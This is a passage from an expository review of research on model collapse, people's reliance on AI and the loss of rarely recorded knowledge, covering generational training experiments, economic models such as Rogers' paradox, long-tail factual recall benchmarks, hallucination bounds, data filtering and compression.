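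An unusual name or technical term lowers the score of the whole passage that contains it, so the filter tends to discard that passage. The next model is trained on fewer such passages and scores them even lower.

The same filter did not harm the trigram model. Le suggests this may be because the model's scores separate whole sentences less sharply. But when Le scored the trigram model's sentences with a second model, trained on separate human text, only 2% of the rare words survived. Selecting sentences that resemble human writing evidently does not protect rare words, since most human writing is about common things. Le also tried favouring sentences with rare words. This preserved 56% of those words, but perplexity grew more than twelvefold, compared with about eightfold without a filter, because the filter also kept errors.

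These results strengthen the suspicion that the confidence filter in Fu, Wang and colleagues' proof would do little for rare knowledge.

Le didn't test filters that check statements against a source. Such a filter could keep an improbable statement because it is true, but only if somebody had kept the source. Le cites a study in which using a detector of machine-written text to select text prevented collapse. This may work because the detector penalises what models write too often.

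### One model or several

Le's lineages have a single model in each generation. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, tested whether several models would degrade less. They divided the same Wikipedia text at random among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of OPT-125m and trained each copy on its own portion. They then pooled the copies' output, shuffled it and divided it among the copies again for the next round. They measured diversity with the Hill-Shannon score, which equals the number of models when they are weighted equally.

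The single model did best at first, when it had the most real text to train on, but its perplexity then climbed quickly. Averaged over all ten rounds, using four models worked best, both with OPT-125m and with GPT-2, an OpenAI model of about the same size. Sixteen models began badly and improved. When the researchers extended the OPT-125m experiment to 20 rounds, the best number of models rose above four.

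The advantage of having several models remained when each round included 10% original text. It grew when Hodel and West switched to a version of OPT with 350 million parameters, because the larger model collapsed faster when used alone or in a pair. Size may therefore not protect successive models from collapse, though this comparison covers only two very small models.

Hodel and West attribute this result to dissimilar models correcting one another's errors. The way the text was divided may also have contributed, because each of the sixteen copies trained on only a sixteenth of it in each round and so had less opportunity to drift from Meta's weights. The experiment measured only average perplexity, so it doesn't show whether the groups kept more rare words or just predicted common ones better. The portions were also random, whereas a model that a community trained on its own records would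 return to the same material in every generation.

### Bags without typical bags

Counting the items in a category can miss a loss within it, as with the bags in the image experiment by Zhang and colleagues. The researchers trained a generator on pictures of T-shirts and bags, with bags making up 20%. Each of the six rounds used 128 pictures, 72 real and 56 from the previous generator. They counted a bag as typical if a classifier scored it at least as high as the median real bag.

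The added noise caused only part of the drop to 57%. Without it, typical bags still fell to 82% of their original share, even though most of the pictures in every round were real. In an average round, the noise raised the share of reused pictures that counted as bags by about two percentage points and lowered the share that counted as typical bags by almost four.

With noise, typical bags fell below half their original share in 35% of lineages, compared with 9% without it. Using more real pictures brought the figure with noise down to 8%, but this took a large increase, from 72 to 112 out of 128.

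A category that makes up a fifth of the data is hardly rare, and the researchers chose how much noise to add. But the measurement problem is more general and also affects Le's word counts. After 12 generations without fresh text, Le's trigram model wrote "struggle of the on that may inheritable detected i hybrids, kept." The output still contains the words "inheritable" and "hybrids" but nothing of what Darwin said about them.

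### Rewriting without retraining

A text can also change without any training, when people pass it through one chatbot after another. In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) had four models rephrase 450 opening sentences from books, film scripts and BBC news 50 times each. Every request contained only the latest version, so the model never saw the original again.

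When the models always chose the most likely next fragment, most sentences soon fell into a loop. Qwen2.5-7B changed "We begin with a prologue" to "We start with a prologue" and back, repeatedly. Llama-3.1-8B replaced "we" with "the story" in the first round, then alternated between "the story" and "the narrative" without restoring "we" in any of the rounds shown.

When the choice of words was partly random, the chains kept producing new sentences. GPT-4o mini wrote an average of 24 to 31 different versions in 50 rounds, depending on the collection, and 104 to 163 in 500 rounds. In roughly 70% of the chains, it was still producing new versions in the last 50 of the 500 rounds. Round-trip translation, from English into another language and back, showed the same split between chains that settled and chains that kept changing.

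More wordings don't mean more information, and once a rewrite drops a detail, later rewrites can restore it only by guessing. Single sentences have few details to lose, so this experiment is only weak evidence of how fast facts disappear from longer texts. Geng and colleagues cite earlier work in which repeated generation distorted information even when the model was told to preserve the meaning. But the model doesn't change during a chain of rewrites, and anyone who still has the original can start again from it.

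### From small models to large ones

The percentages from these experiments are poor forecasts for leading models, partly because leading models are much larger. *It's All Training* (2026) cites an estimate that a language model can store about two bits of knowledge per parameter. At that rate, OPT-125m could hold about 30 megabytes, while a model with a trillion parameters could hold 250 gigabytes, including much rarer facts. The extra capacity doesn't help with facts that are missing from the training text.

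Schaeffer and colleagues note that leading developers have also kept their older human text. This puts them much closer to the bottom row of Le's table than to the top one. The filter results may apply better to these developers, since a developer who keeps everything still has to choose what to train on. Le predicts that selecting for probable text will speed up the loss of rare knowledge in large models as well. The effect could be weaker in large models, because a model that has learned a rare fact assigns it a higher probability.

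Much synthetic text is now made by rephrasing existing web pages, whereas the models in these lineages wrote freely. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) distinguishes this rephrasing from textbook-style text, which a model composes itself. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) describes a rephrased collection of 486 billion tokens. Its creators chose the recipe by training new models on mixtures of rephrased and other text. If a person wrote the original page, the rephrased version is one step away from human writing, while the text in Le's last generation could be 12 steps away.

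A single rewriting step can still lose a detail. To try to prevent this, *RePro* (2025) trains the rewriting model with rewards for staying close to the original in meaning, structure and length. But a similarity score for a whole passage may barely change if one name or date is missing. *AFCS* (2026) describes a more direct method that first extracts the individual facts from a source, then generates text for each one.

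None of this helps a document that nobody selects for rewriting. *It's All Training*, a paper from the company PleIAs and several universities, describes models with up to 13 billion parameters trained entirely on text generated from 58,698 Wikipedia articles. Most came from a list of 50,000 "vital" articles that Wikipedia's volunteers rank by importance. The researchers used all sections of the top 10,000 articles but only the opening summary of the other 40,000. They acknowledge that their selection reflects the interests of English-speaking contributors, although about a fifth of the generated text is in other languages.

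On subjects from the chosen articles, Wikipedia supported 46% of the statements in the 13-billion-parameter model's answers, compared with 38% for a model trained on about 40 times as much text. The researchers then asked it about the subjects of 600 other Wikipedia articles, which volunteers had rated as good but not vital. The 13-billion-parameter model declined to answer for 67% of them. When it did answer, 62% of the statements the researchers could check were right, down from 82% for the chosen articles. A model of similar working size trained on the web declined 7% of the time and got 81% of its checkable statements right.

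The refusals are partly deliberate, since a fifth of the training questions called for a refusal, a correction or a hedge. They are more useful to a reader than a confident mistake because they show that something is missing. But the gap opened in a single generation, before any copying from model to model. The articles it affected had earned a quality rating on one of the world's most-read websites.

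## Economic and social-learning models of people who rely on AI

In the experiments with successive AI models, researchers decided how much fresh text each generation received. Outside the laboratory, that amount depends on how many people still look things up, try things out and write down what they find, and a good AI gives them less reason to do so. Economists and researchers in cultural evolution have modeled this choice mathematically, with people weighing the effort of finding something out themselves against the convenience of another source.

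### Cheap knowledge from the middle

Peterson's simulation has 25 people and runs for 100 rounds. It represents all knowledge as a bell curve, with common knowledge in the middle and rare knowledge in the tails. In each round, a person can take a random sample from the whole curve, take a sample from an AI with less effort, or do nothing. The first option is like spending a day in an archive, and the second is like reading a two-paragraph summary. The AI's samples never fall more than 0.75 standard deviations from the centre, so they leave out more than 40% of the curve. Public knowledge is a curve fitted to the 100 most recent samples from either source.

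People earn a reward when their sample moves public knowledge closer to the truth, much as an inventor earns money from a patent. Rare knowledge therefore becomes more valuable as it becomes scarcer, which gives people a reason to return to the archive. But they can't tell beforehand how much a sample will earn, so they rely on what each kind of sample earned in earlier rounds.

The Hellinger distance measures the gap between public knowledge and the truth. It is 0 for identical curves and 1 for curves that don't overlap. After nine generations, the distance is 0.09 if AI samples cost as much as full ones, 0.22 if they are 20% cheaper and 0.40 if they are 50% cheaper. By these figures, a 20% discount makes the gap about 2.4 times as wide and a 50% discount about 4.4 times as wide, although Peterson gives 3.2 for the 50% discount.

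People who update their estimates quickly notice sooner that rare samples have become valuable, which can offset a larger discount. The discount does little harm if the AI covers everything within two standard deviations of the mean, about 95% of the curve, but a great deal of harm if the cut-off is a quarter of a standard deviation.

The result also depends heavily on generational turnover. By default, a new generation takes over every ten rounds. It treats the public curve it inherits as the full range of knowledge and searches only within it, and the AI's cut-off moves inward too. Without turnover, public knowledge loses part of its tails and then stays stable, which isn't collapse by Peterson's definition. With turnover, public knowledge keeps narrowing, and changing the length of a generation to three or twenty rounds makes little difference.

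The progressive narrowing therefore comes from the assumption that people inherit their predecessors' idea of what exists. Someone who has never heard of household books won't go looking for one. But real generations also inherit catalogues and footnotes, which point to things nobody has read for decades, so the simulation may overstate this effect. Its reward rule understates the narrowing, because a real reader who rediscovers the larch salve isn't rewarded in proportion to what she adds to public knowledge. Peterson calls the curve "simply a metaphor", and his distances can't be used to estimate how fast real knowledge might narrow.

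### Learning that benefits strangers

The people in that simulation receive a reward for everything they add to public knowledge, whereas *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) assumes that people receive nothing for their contributions.

In this model, every decision needs general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and context-specific knowledge, such as one patient's symptoms. A doctor who works through a difficult case learns about both. She benefits from treating the patient correctly, but what she adds to general medical knowledge mostly benefits strangers, and her own share of that benefit is too small to affect how hard she works. An AI that gives good advice about the individual patient replaces the learning that benefited her, so she studies less and medicine loses what she would have contributed.

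General knowledge instead increases her effort, because symptoms mean more to someone who understands the disease. The model uses an extreme version of this idea, in which context-specific knowledge has no value without general knowledge.

Let X be the precision of public knowledge, which is higher when the typical error in what everyone knows is smaller. In each period, people's learning adds an amount L. The world then changes by a random amount with variance Σ², which makes some of the knowledge obsolete. The next period's precision, X′, follows from

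1/X′ = 1/(X + L) + Σ².

If Σ² is 0.1, precision can never exceed 10. With X = 5 and L = 5, learning raises precision to 10 and change brings it back down to 5, so knowledge holds steady. If L drops to 2 and stays there, X settles at about 3.6. But L will fall further, because poorer public knowledge makes learning less worthwhile and people cut their effort again.

Whether this spiral stops depends on the elasticity of effort, the percentage by which effort changes when its reward changes by 1%. Knowledge recovers if the elasticity is below 4 and keeps falling if it is above 4. When X is small, the effort needed to maintain it is proportional to X², so half as much knowledge needs a quarter of the effort. The reward for effort is proportional to √X. With an elasticity of 2, halving X therefore halves people's effort, which is still more than the quarter needed. With an elasticity of 6, effort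 falls to an eighth, which is too little to maintain even the reduced knowledge.

Above that line, public knowledge settles at either a high level or zero, depending on whether it starts above or below a tipping point. More accurate advice raises the tipping point, and beyond a critical accuracy the high level no longer exists, so knowledge falls to zero from any starting point. Below the line, knowledge does not get stuck at zero, but more accurate advice still lowers the level at which it settles, and people's welfare approaches zero as accuracy grows without limit.

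Better pooling of what people learn always helps in this model. If a doctor's findings reach a million colleagues instead of a thousand, the same effort adds more to public knowledge, which makes everyone's studies more worthwhile. The MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a plain-language summary of the research, gives public forums, professional networks and open repositories as examples of ways to pool knowledge. But the returns diminish steeply because, in large communities, the critical accuracy grows with the logarithm of the number of people who share knowledge. A community would have to square its size to withstand advice twice as accurate.

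Acemoglu and colleagues don't distinguish rare general knowledge from common general knowledge. But if each tradition pools its knowledge separately, their formula gives small traditions a lower critical accuracy. AI advice at a level of accuracy that leaves cardiology intact could then end the study of Alpine remedies, though AI advice on Alpine remedies is probably less accurate.

Pooling is also less certain to help when an AI does it. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (2026) describes an AI that combines people's current beliefs into a single signal and feeds it back to them. People then adjust their beliefs, and the AI forms its next signal from the adjusted beliefs. The eventual consensus can be closer to the truth or further from it than it would have been without the AI.

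### Objections to the collapse trap

Kallel and El Louadi (2026) point out in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* that nobody has measured the elasticity on which the trap depends. The threshold of 4 is demanding, because a 10% fall in the reward for learning would have to make people cut their effort by more than a third. Doctors and lawyers probably respond less than that, because their licences and reputations depend on what they know. Volunteers who transcribe parish registers for pleasure may hardly respond at all. But if people's contribution to general knowledge varies with the square of their effort, an elasticity of 2 is enough.

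The model also leaves out differences between people. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that each period has a new set of identical people who all choose the same effort, with no older generation alongside them. Even a small group that kept learning regardless of AI would prevent knowledge from falling to zero, because it would add a constant amount to L, though knowledge could still settle at a low level.

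The assumption that personal advice is worthless without general knowledge also seems too strong. A navigation app gets a driver home even if she can't read a map. If context-specific knowledge has some value on its own, people always have some reason to study their own cases, and the general knowledge they produce along the way prevents a complete collapse.

Kallel and El Louadi add that people had similar fears about writing and printing, and that these proved wrong. Peterson mentions one critic, Yeh Meng-te, who argued in the twelfth century that the spread of books had led scholars to stop memorising and comparing texts, so that errors multiplied. The history of failed alarms is a reason to be cautious about new ones, but it is weaker evidence about oral traditions, because whatever writing displaced would seldom have left a written trace.

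Oddly, the AI's advice in the model also stays just as accurate after general knowledge has disappeared. Kallel and El Louadi list worsening advice among the model's testable predictions, but its basic equations treat accuracy as fixed. If advice did get worse, people would have a reason to start learning again.

### Limiting the accuracy of AI

Acemoglu and colleagues propose that a regulator could limit the accuracy of AI advice by adding random noise to it. The best policy of this kind has two phases. If public knowledge has fallen below the tipping point, the regulator first withholds the advice until knowledge recovers. The regulator then permanently allows advice up to the accuracy that gives the highest long-run welfare. A society with enough public knowledge can skip the first phase. If knowledge has fallen below even the tipping point that applies without AI, a complete ban can no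 longer restore it.

A cap would harm people who need advice. In medicine, it would lead to wrong diagnoses that the AI could have avoided. The calculation also gives the moratorium no weight, because it scores a policy by average welfare over an infinite future, and a finite period does not affect that average. Anyone who cares about present patients would judge the moratorium more harshly.

Kallel and El Louadi consider the cap politically unworkable. No developer wants to weaken its own product, and an international agreement would have to define accuracy and find a way to verify it. They think rules within single professions, or warnings like those on medicines, are more feasible, but they prefer better pooling to either. A general cap also seems poorly suited to protecting rare knowledge, because AI already tends to be least accurate on rare subjects.

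### Askers, learners and Rogers' paradox

The outcome is different if an AI's accuracy depends on what people write. The reasoning goes back to a puzzle that Alan Rogers published in 1988, now called Rogers' paradox. In a changing world, some people put effort into finding out for themselves what works, and others avoid that effort by copying. Copiers do better while they are few, because most of the people they copy have up-to-date knowledge. As copiers multiply, they increasingly copy one another's outdated habits, until they do no better than those who find out for themselves. At that point, people are on average no better off than if no one could copy.

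*Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction* (Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky, 2025) simulates 1,000 people and an AI that takes on the population's average knowledge after each round. Learning for oneself succeeds about 63% of the time once penalties are included. People who know what works have a 93% chance of surviving a round, compared with 85% for the others. In the long run, about 58% of the population know what works, whether they can only learn for themselves or can also copy the AI without penalty.

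Le applies the paradox to language models that train on people's writing. A right answer is worth 1. A learner pays c to find out and is always right, so she is left with 1 − c. An asker pays practically nothing and is right with probability a, the AI's accuracy. Both write down what they believe, and the next AI trains on this text along with some that the current AI wrote. If a is higher than 1 − c, more people ask, the training text fills up with old answers and accuracy falls. If a is lower, people go back to learning. The system settles at

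a = 1 − c.

With a cost of 0.3, the AI is right 70% of the time and everyone's payoff is 0.7, the same as before the AI existed. Payoffs rise at first, while most people still learn and the AI is accurate, and then fall back to 0.7.

How many learners this takes depends on how fast the world changes. Let f be the fresh share of the training text, which comes from learners, and u the chance that a fact changes before the next AI appears. With perfect copying, accuracy settles where

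a = (1 − u)(f + (1 − f)a).

For a = 0.7 and u = 0.05, the required fresh share f is about 0.12. About one in eight people have to find things out for themselves if people write all the training text, and about three in ten if the AI writes 60% of it. If copying preserves only 90% of the facts, the required fresh share rises to about 0.29, and it is 0.19 even if no fact ever changes. If copying is otherwise perfect but the AI always gives the majority version of a fact, the required share is about 0.32, because the AI's answer stays wrong until the new version outnumbers the old one.

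This threatens rare knowledge, which is expensive to find. If a trip to the archive costs 80% of what the answer is worth, the AI's accuracy settles at 20%. If the trip costs more than the answer is worth, nobody goes. Better training methods don't change this in the long run, because people respond to higher accuracy by learning less.

The formula also assumes that people know how often the AI is right. Collins and colleagues cite research suggesting that they often don't. A reader who can't tell that an answer about the salve is wrong will keep asking the AI, and accuracy can then fall below 1 − c.

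The paradox is less severe when the cost of learning varies between people. Le spreads costs evenly between 0 and 0.6, keeping the average at 0.3, and has the AI write 30% of the training text. People with low costs keep learning, and the AI's accuracy settles at 0.81. The average payoff is 0.84, compared with 0.70 without AI. People with the highest costs gain the most. The payoff for someone with a cost of 0.6 rises from 0.4 to 0.81, while people who still learn for themselves gain nothing.

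### Checking the answers

Making the AI's answers easy to check has a larger effect. Suppose checking an answer against the facts reduces an asker's payoff by 0.05, and finding the right answer herself, which she does only if the AI is wrong, reduces it by another 0.3. Her expected payoff is then 1 − 0.05 − 0.3(1 − a), where a is the probability that the AI is right, and everything she writes down is correct. Checking and simply asking give the same payoff when a is 1 − 0.05/0.7, or about 0.93, which is also the average payoff. Le proves that this outcome is stable but has not tested it with real users.

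The accuracy formula requires about 68% of the training text to come from people who checked, so if the AI writes 30% of the text, nearly everyone has to check. The advantage over Rogers' outcome disappears once the model's cost of checking reaches 0.21. To check an answer about the salve, a reader has to find the priest's book, which takes about as much work as looking up the recipe in the first place. Checking therefore helps least with facts that have a single obscure source, unless somebody has put the source online and the AI links to it.

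Collins and colleagues also found that collective knowledge improves when people look at the AI's answer and learn for themselves if it fails. Deciding beforehand when to avoid the AI reduces reliance on it but leaves collective knowledge at Rogers' level, because people who avoid the AI don't correct anything.

They then assume that using AI weakens people's own ability to learn. Each use lowers a person's success rate by 10% of its current value, leaving about 35% of the original rate after ten uses. Collective knowledge settles below the level that checking would otherwise sustain. But if people can also learn from one another, they gradually turn to other people instead of the AI, even though this takes more effort, and knowledge stays high. This works only while there are still people to learn from, which may not be the case for a craft with one elderly practitioner.

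### When someone else bears part of the damage

In Le's model, an asker bears all the consequences of a wrong answer, so in the long run people end up no worse off than before AI. Baumann, Akçay and Plotkin (2026), in *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse*, find a worse outcome for people by modeling them as working in pairs and sharing the benefits. Each person can do her part of the work, give it to an AI or do nothing. The AI costs less, but the quality of its work falls as more people use it, because its output enters its training data.

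In one of their examples, a person's own work costs her 2 and gives her and her partner 2.25 each, so both end up with 2.5 if both do their own work. Using AI costs 1.5. People switch to it until each user loses as much from lower quality as the 0.5 she saves, which happens when half of them use it. But her partner also loses 0.5 and saves nothing from her switch, so the average payoff falls from 2.5 to 2.25.

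Baumann and colleagues prove that AI always lowers the average payoff from work that people would have done without it, if some of them still do the work themselves once AI is available. For work that nobody would have done, AI raises the average payoff even if its quality declines. They give the example of automatic transcription, which could be applied to a parish register that no volunteer had time to transcribe. Habit can undo some of the gain, since people who get used to AI for chores may also use it for work where it leaves everyone worse off.

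The proof assumes that AI never does better work than people, which no longer holds for many tasks. It also assumes the decline in quality instead of deriving it from how developers train models. Developers who keep their older human text can avoid much of that decline.

### New knowledge from AI

The basic versions of these models treat people as the only source of new knowledge. Kallel and El Louadi call this the most vulnerable assumption in the work of Acemoglu and colleagues, and point to AlphaFold, an AI system whose predictions of protein structures are available to biologists everywhere. The assumption is now plainly wrong in mathematics. Acemoglu and colleagues themselves cite Fawzi and colleagues (2022), whose AI system found faster ways to multiply matrices, or grids of numbers.

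An extension of the Acemoglu and colleagues model allows for such discoveries. AI adds a fixed amount S to public knowledge in each period, through what they call synthetic data, and the equation becomes

1/X′ = 1/(X + L + S) + Σ².

Public knowledge then cannot fall to zero. In the example with Σ² = 0.1, an S of 5 would hold X at 5 even if nobody learned anything. More accurate personal advice still reduces people's effort, so public knowledge ends up lower than it would with the same discoveries and less accurate advice.

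In another extension, a more accurate AI also pools people's knowledge better. Even if pooling grows exponentially with accuracy, public knowledge dwindles when that growth rate is less than half the elasticity of effort.

Acemoglu and colleagues expect AI to produce new knowledge mainly where a computer can check the results, as in games and formal proofs. Collins and colleagues show why accuracy matters by simulating an AI that can learn directly from the world as well as from people. When learning took the AI little effort, collective knowledge rose well above Rogers' level if the AI was usually right, but fell if it was often wrong, unless people checked its answers.

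A computer can't check local and historical facts the way it can check a formal proof, which contains everything needed to verify it. No computation can establish that people in one valley treated burns with larch resin and tallow. If an AI proposed the same mixture and a laboratory found that it works, the result wouldn't show that anyone in the valley had used it. The AI could guess at the valley's remedies from those used nearby, but only a document, an object or somebody's memory could confirm the guess.

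AI can still add to historical knowledge where evidence survives. It can transcribe a scanned household book that nobody has read for two centuries and lead a historian to the recipe. Kallel and El Louadi note that AI can increase what each hour of human effort contributes to public knowledge, for instance by helping a doctor turn a difficult case into a published report. A volunteer with a box of old letters could benefit in the same way. S could therefore be substantial for neglected records as long as unread scans remain.

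## Tests of whether models know rarely recorded facts

The economic models describe an AI's accuracy with a single number, but a language model is far more accurate on some subjects than others. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) measured how much accuracy depends on how many training documents mention a fact. For each trivia question, they counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject of the question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about which city the poet came from. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of questions correctly when about ten documents mentioned both, and more than 55% when about 10,000 did.

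These counts are overestimates, because a document can mention Dante and Florence without saying that he was born there. When the researchers read a sample of 300 matching documents, only a third contained the answer. Ten matches may therefore mean that only three or four documents state the fact.

People who were given the source text did best on questions about the rarest facts, which suggests that those questions are not inherently harder. The researchers also trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters twice, the second time without any of the documents that matched a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had matched many documents but hardly changed on those that had matched few, because the first model had seldom answered those correctly.

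Accuracy improved with model size, but slowly. Kandpal and colleagues extrapolated the trend and concluded that a model like BLOOM would need over 10¹⁸ parameters to match people on questions with fewer than 100 matching documents, though their introduction gives 10¹⁵. Even the lower figure is more than 5,000 times BLOOM's size.

### Stored but not recalled

That forecast now looks much too pessimistic, at least for facts that Wikipedia records. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It separated wrong answers about facts a model had never stored from wrong answers about facts it had stored but failed to retrieve.

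In the storage test, the model received the article's own text, typically about 100 words, up to the point where the answer appears, and had to finish the sentence or answer a question about it. In the recall test, the model had to answer four questions without that text. Two asked for the fact in the article's order (where did Oasis play its first gig?) and two in reverse (which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club?).

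The table shows results for Google's Gemini 3 Pro on facts from the least-viewed 20% of pages and the most-viewed 20%. "Reasoning" means the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers.

| Gemini 3 Pro | Least-viewed pages | Most-viewed pages | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts stored | 94.5% | 99.5% | 5 |
| Stored facts recalled without reasoning | 63% | 85% | 21 |
| Stored facts recalled with reasoning | 83% | 96% | 12.5 |

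The model has therefore stored most of the rare facts it gets wrong. With reasoning, the models built for it recovered 40–65% of the stored facts they had failed to recall directly, but at most 20% of the facts they hadn't stored. If reasoning only improved the models' guesses, it should have helped with both. Multiple-choice questions also bring out stored knowledge. Models had more trouble producing answers to the reversed questions, but recognised the right answer in a list about as easily in either direction.

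A fact counted as stored if the model passed either of two tasks, but as recalled only if it passed all four questions. This stricter test for recall lowers the recall figures and may exaggerate the gap between rare and popular facts. Page views are also a poor measure of how rarely people have recorded something. Developers often include Wikipedia several times in their training data, so a page with few readers may have influenced the model far more than a volunteer's transcription of the priest's book.

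### Facts beyond Wikipedia's better-known pages

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tests rarer facts, with 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity. Some ask for the research field of a little-cited computer scientist and one verifiable detail, such as a paper or a co-author. Li tested 201 models. GPT-5.5 averaged about 83% over all levels and scored 67% on the sixth. On the seventh, the best models scored 22–28%, partly through lucky guesses.

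The low scores at the top levels result partly from how Li built the test. Li assigned questions to levels according to which of six reference models could answer them, so the seventh level consists mainly of questions that the strongest model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had missed. Li also dropped questions that a smaller reference model got right and a larger one got wrong, which makes knowledge look more closely tied to model size than it may be.

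Still, the link with size is strong. Among 93 open models, each tenfold increase in parameters added about 16 percentage points to the score. Across 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, Li found no detectable effect of release date after allowing for size. Developers have learned to fit more reasoning skill into small models, but a date or a name can't be worked out from other knowledge, so storing it takes up space in the model. A newer model is therefore unlikely to answer questions about larch salve better than an older one of the same size.

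The best models store facts from Wikipedia's less-read pages almost as well as those from its popular pages, and reasoning removes about two-fifths of the remaining gap in recall. The gap is still wide for more obscure facts. The tests use different questions, so their results can't be combined into one figure for progress since BLOOM.

Search helps models answer factual questions a great deal. Kandpal and colleagues found that giving a model the right paragraph improved its answers most on rare facts. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that a smaller model with search clearly beat a larger one without it on short factual questions. But search can only find what is in the collection. *Salient Knowledge Pathways* (2026) describes a system that answers questions about images using documents from Wikipedia and its sister database Wikidata. It was right 74% of the time about subjects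 whose pages had more than 10,000 views a month, and 41% of the time about those with fewer than 100. Among 1,200 failures, 26% involved a subject that was missing from the collection. In another 12%, the system didn't find a document that was there, and in 8% it found the right document but still answered wrongly.

### The share of facts seen once

A model asked for a fact it has never seen can give no answer or make one up. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves a lower limit on how often a model will make something up after it has learned to predict text but before post-training. Its example is birthdays, which follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it hasn't seen.

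The limit depends on the share of questions about people whose birthdays never appeared in the training data. A method that goes back to Alan Turing estimates that share from the number of birthdays that appeared exactly once. Kestemont and colleagues estimated the number of lost romances in a similar way.

Let s be the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once, E the number of possible wrong answers to each question, and N the number of training examples. With at least 99% probability,

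error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. For answers to which the model gives a probability above 1/E, δ is the difference between their share of the model's output and their share of the training data. Ordinary training tends to make δ small.

Suppose 20% of 100 million training examples state a birthday that appears only once. Each person has 364 possible wrong dates, so 2/E is about 0.005, and the third term is about 0.015. If δ is zero, the model gives a wrong date at least 18% of the time. With only a million examples, the third term grows to about 0.12 and the guaranteed minimum error rate falls below 8%, so the formula is informative only for large collections.

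The number of facts that appear only once in the training data indicates roughly how many errors a model will make, but those facts aren't necessarily the ones it gets wrong. A program that remembered every birthday in its training data and guessed the rest would still make about that many errors.

The proof assumes that every answer is equally likely and independent of the others, that each fact can be written in only one way, and that the training data contain no mistakes. It also assumes that questions come up as often as they do in the training data. A historian who asks mostly about obscure people should therefore expect more errors than the formula gives. An earlier version of the argument, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), did not include prompts or "I don't know" answers, and its simplest limit required that no unseen fact be much more likely than the average unseen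 fact.

A model can escape the limit by saying "I don't know", though this increases δ, and post-training can teach it to do so. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers have had little reason to teach this, because most tests give no more credit for "I don't know" than for a wrong answer. They propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. At a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points, so guessing raises the expected score only if the model is more than 90% sure.

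Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, runs a widely used test that already penalises wrong answers. Its net score runs from −100 to 100, rewards right answers and treats refusals as neutral. Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that even the best models scored only slightly above zero when the test came out. The company has since removed questions that had become too easy, and on the resulting version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Gemini 4 Carbon scores 54. The most accurate model, Claude Fable 5.1, gets 68% of the questions right. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, which means that of the questions it failed to answer correctly, it gave wrong answers to only 4% and declined most of the others.

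The questions come from fields such as law, health and business, so they are difficult but not always about rare facts. Still, the scores show that a model can learn to decline instead of guessing.

### Text that filters remove

Before training, developers discard most of what crawlers collect, including spam, duplicates and pages that an automatic filter scores as poor. This filtering can improve the resulting models. In *Repetition over Diversity* (2026), German language models that made several passes over a small, strictly filtered collection beat models that made one pass over a larger, less filtered one.

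Quality filters judge text by how closely it resembles examples their makers chose. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) cites research in which filters trained on Wikipedia and the OpenWebText collection favoured writing from wealthy, educated and urban areas. Text in minority dialects and small languages can disappear before this filtering, because the software that sorts pages by language often fails to recognise it.

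*Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) looked for African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar, in 12 training collections. One of these, C4, exists in two versions, with and without a blocklist that removes pages containing certain words. The blocklist cut the number of documents by about 8%, from 395 million to 365 million, but cut those that a classifier had labelled as African American Language by 37%, from 447,032 to 280,604.

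Some of that difference may not be a loss of genuine writing. Native speakers who read a sample of the labelled texts found features of the dialect in fewer than half. Many of the others were lists of search terms and rappers' names. But the blocklist also reduced the frequency of every grammatical feature of the dialect that the researchers measured, and it changed which features were most common. Sentences without a form of "to be", such as "he running", were the most affected. Most of the 16 quality filters that Deas and colleagues tested were also more likely to keep the English associated with white Americans than to keep this dialect.

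More text wouldn't necessarily improve representation. According to Deas and colleagues, more than a quarter of the African American Language texts in C4 may be unsuitable for a model to imitate, and some apparent examples came from companies' social media accounts.

The evidence on filters for other languages is more reassuring. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) found that a model trained on text chosen by an adapted English filter did about as well on tests of regional and cultural knowledge as one trained on text chosen by the strongest multilingual alternative. But both models were trained on filtered text, so the comparison can't reveal a loss that both filters cause.

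Models can still know facts from pages that quality filters discard. In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,094 questions from pages that a standard quality filter rejects and put them to 32 models. The three strongest gave at least one acceptable answer to more than 97% of the questions. However, the researchers kept a question only if authoritative sources elsewhere on the web confirmed the answers. The test therefore excluded facts found online only on rejected pages, such as a recipe with no other online copy, and these are the facts that filtering harms most.

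### Compression and further training

Developers compress models to make them cheaper to run. Pruning removes parameters, quantisation stores each one with fewer bits, and distillation trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one. The argument that compression harms a model's knowledge of rare facts rests mostly on estimates of how much information a model can store.

Li cites estimates that models hold about two to four bits of factual knowledge per parameter. A model that stores each parameter in 16 bits therefore has much more space than its facts need. At four bits it has little to spare, and at two bits a model that was already full would have to lose something, since no parameter can hold more information than the bits that store it. Li's comparison of open models suggests that a distilled model a tenth the size of the original would score about 16 points lower overall. The drop would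 be about 30 points at the fourth level of obscurity, 7 at the easiest level, and 2 at the hardest, where the larger model knows little to begin with.

Li compared separately trained models, so these figures are a forecast of what distillation might do. Measuring the loss would require asking one model the same questions before and after compression and sorting the results by how rare each fact is.

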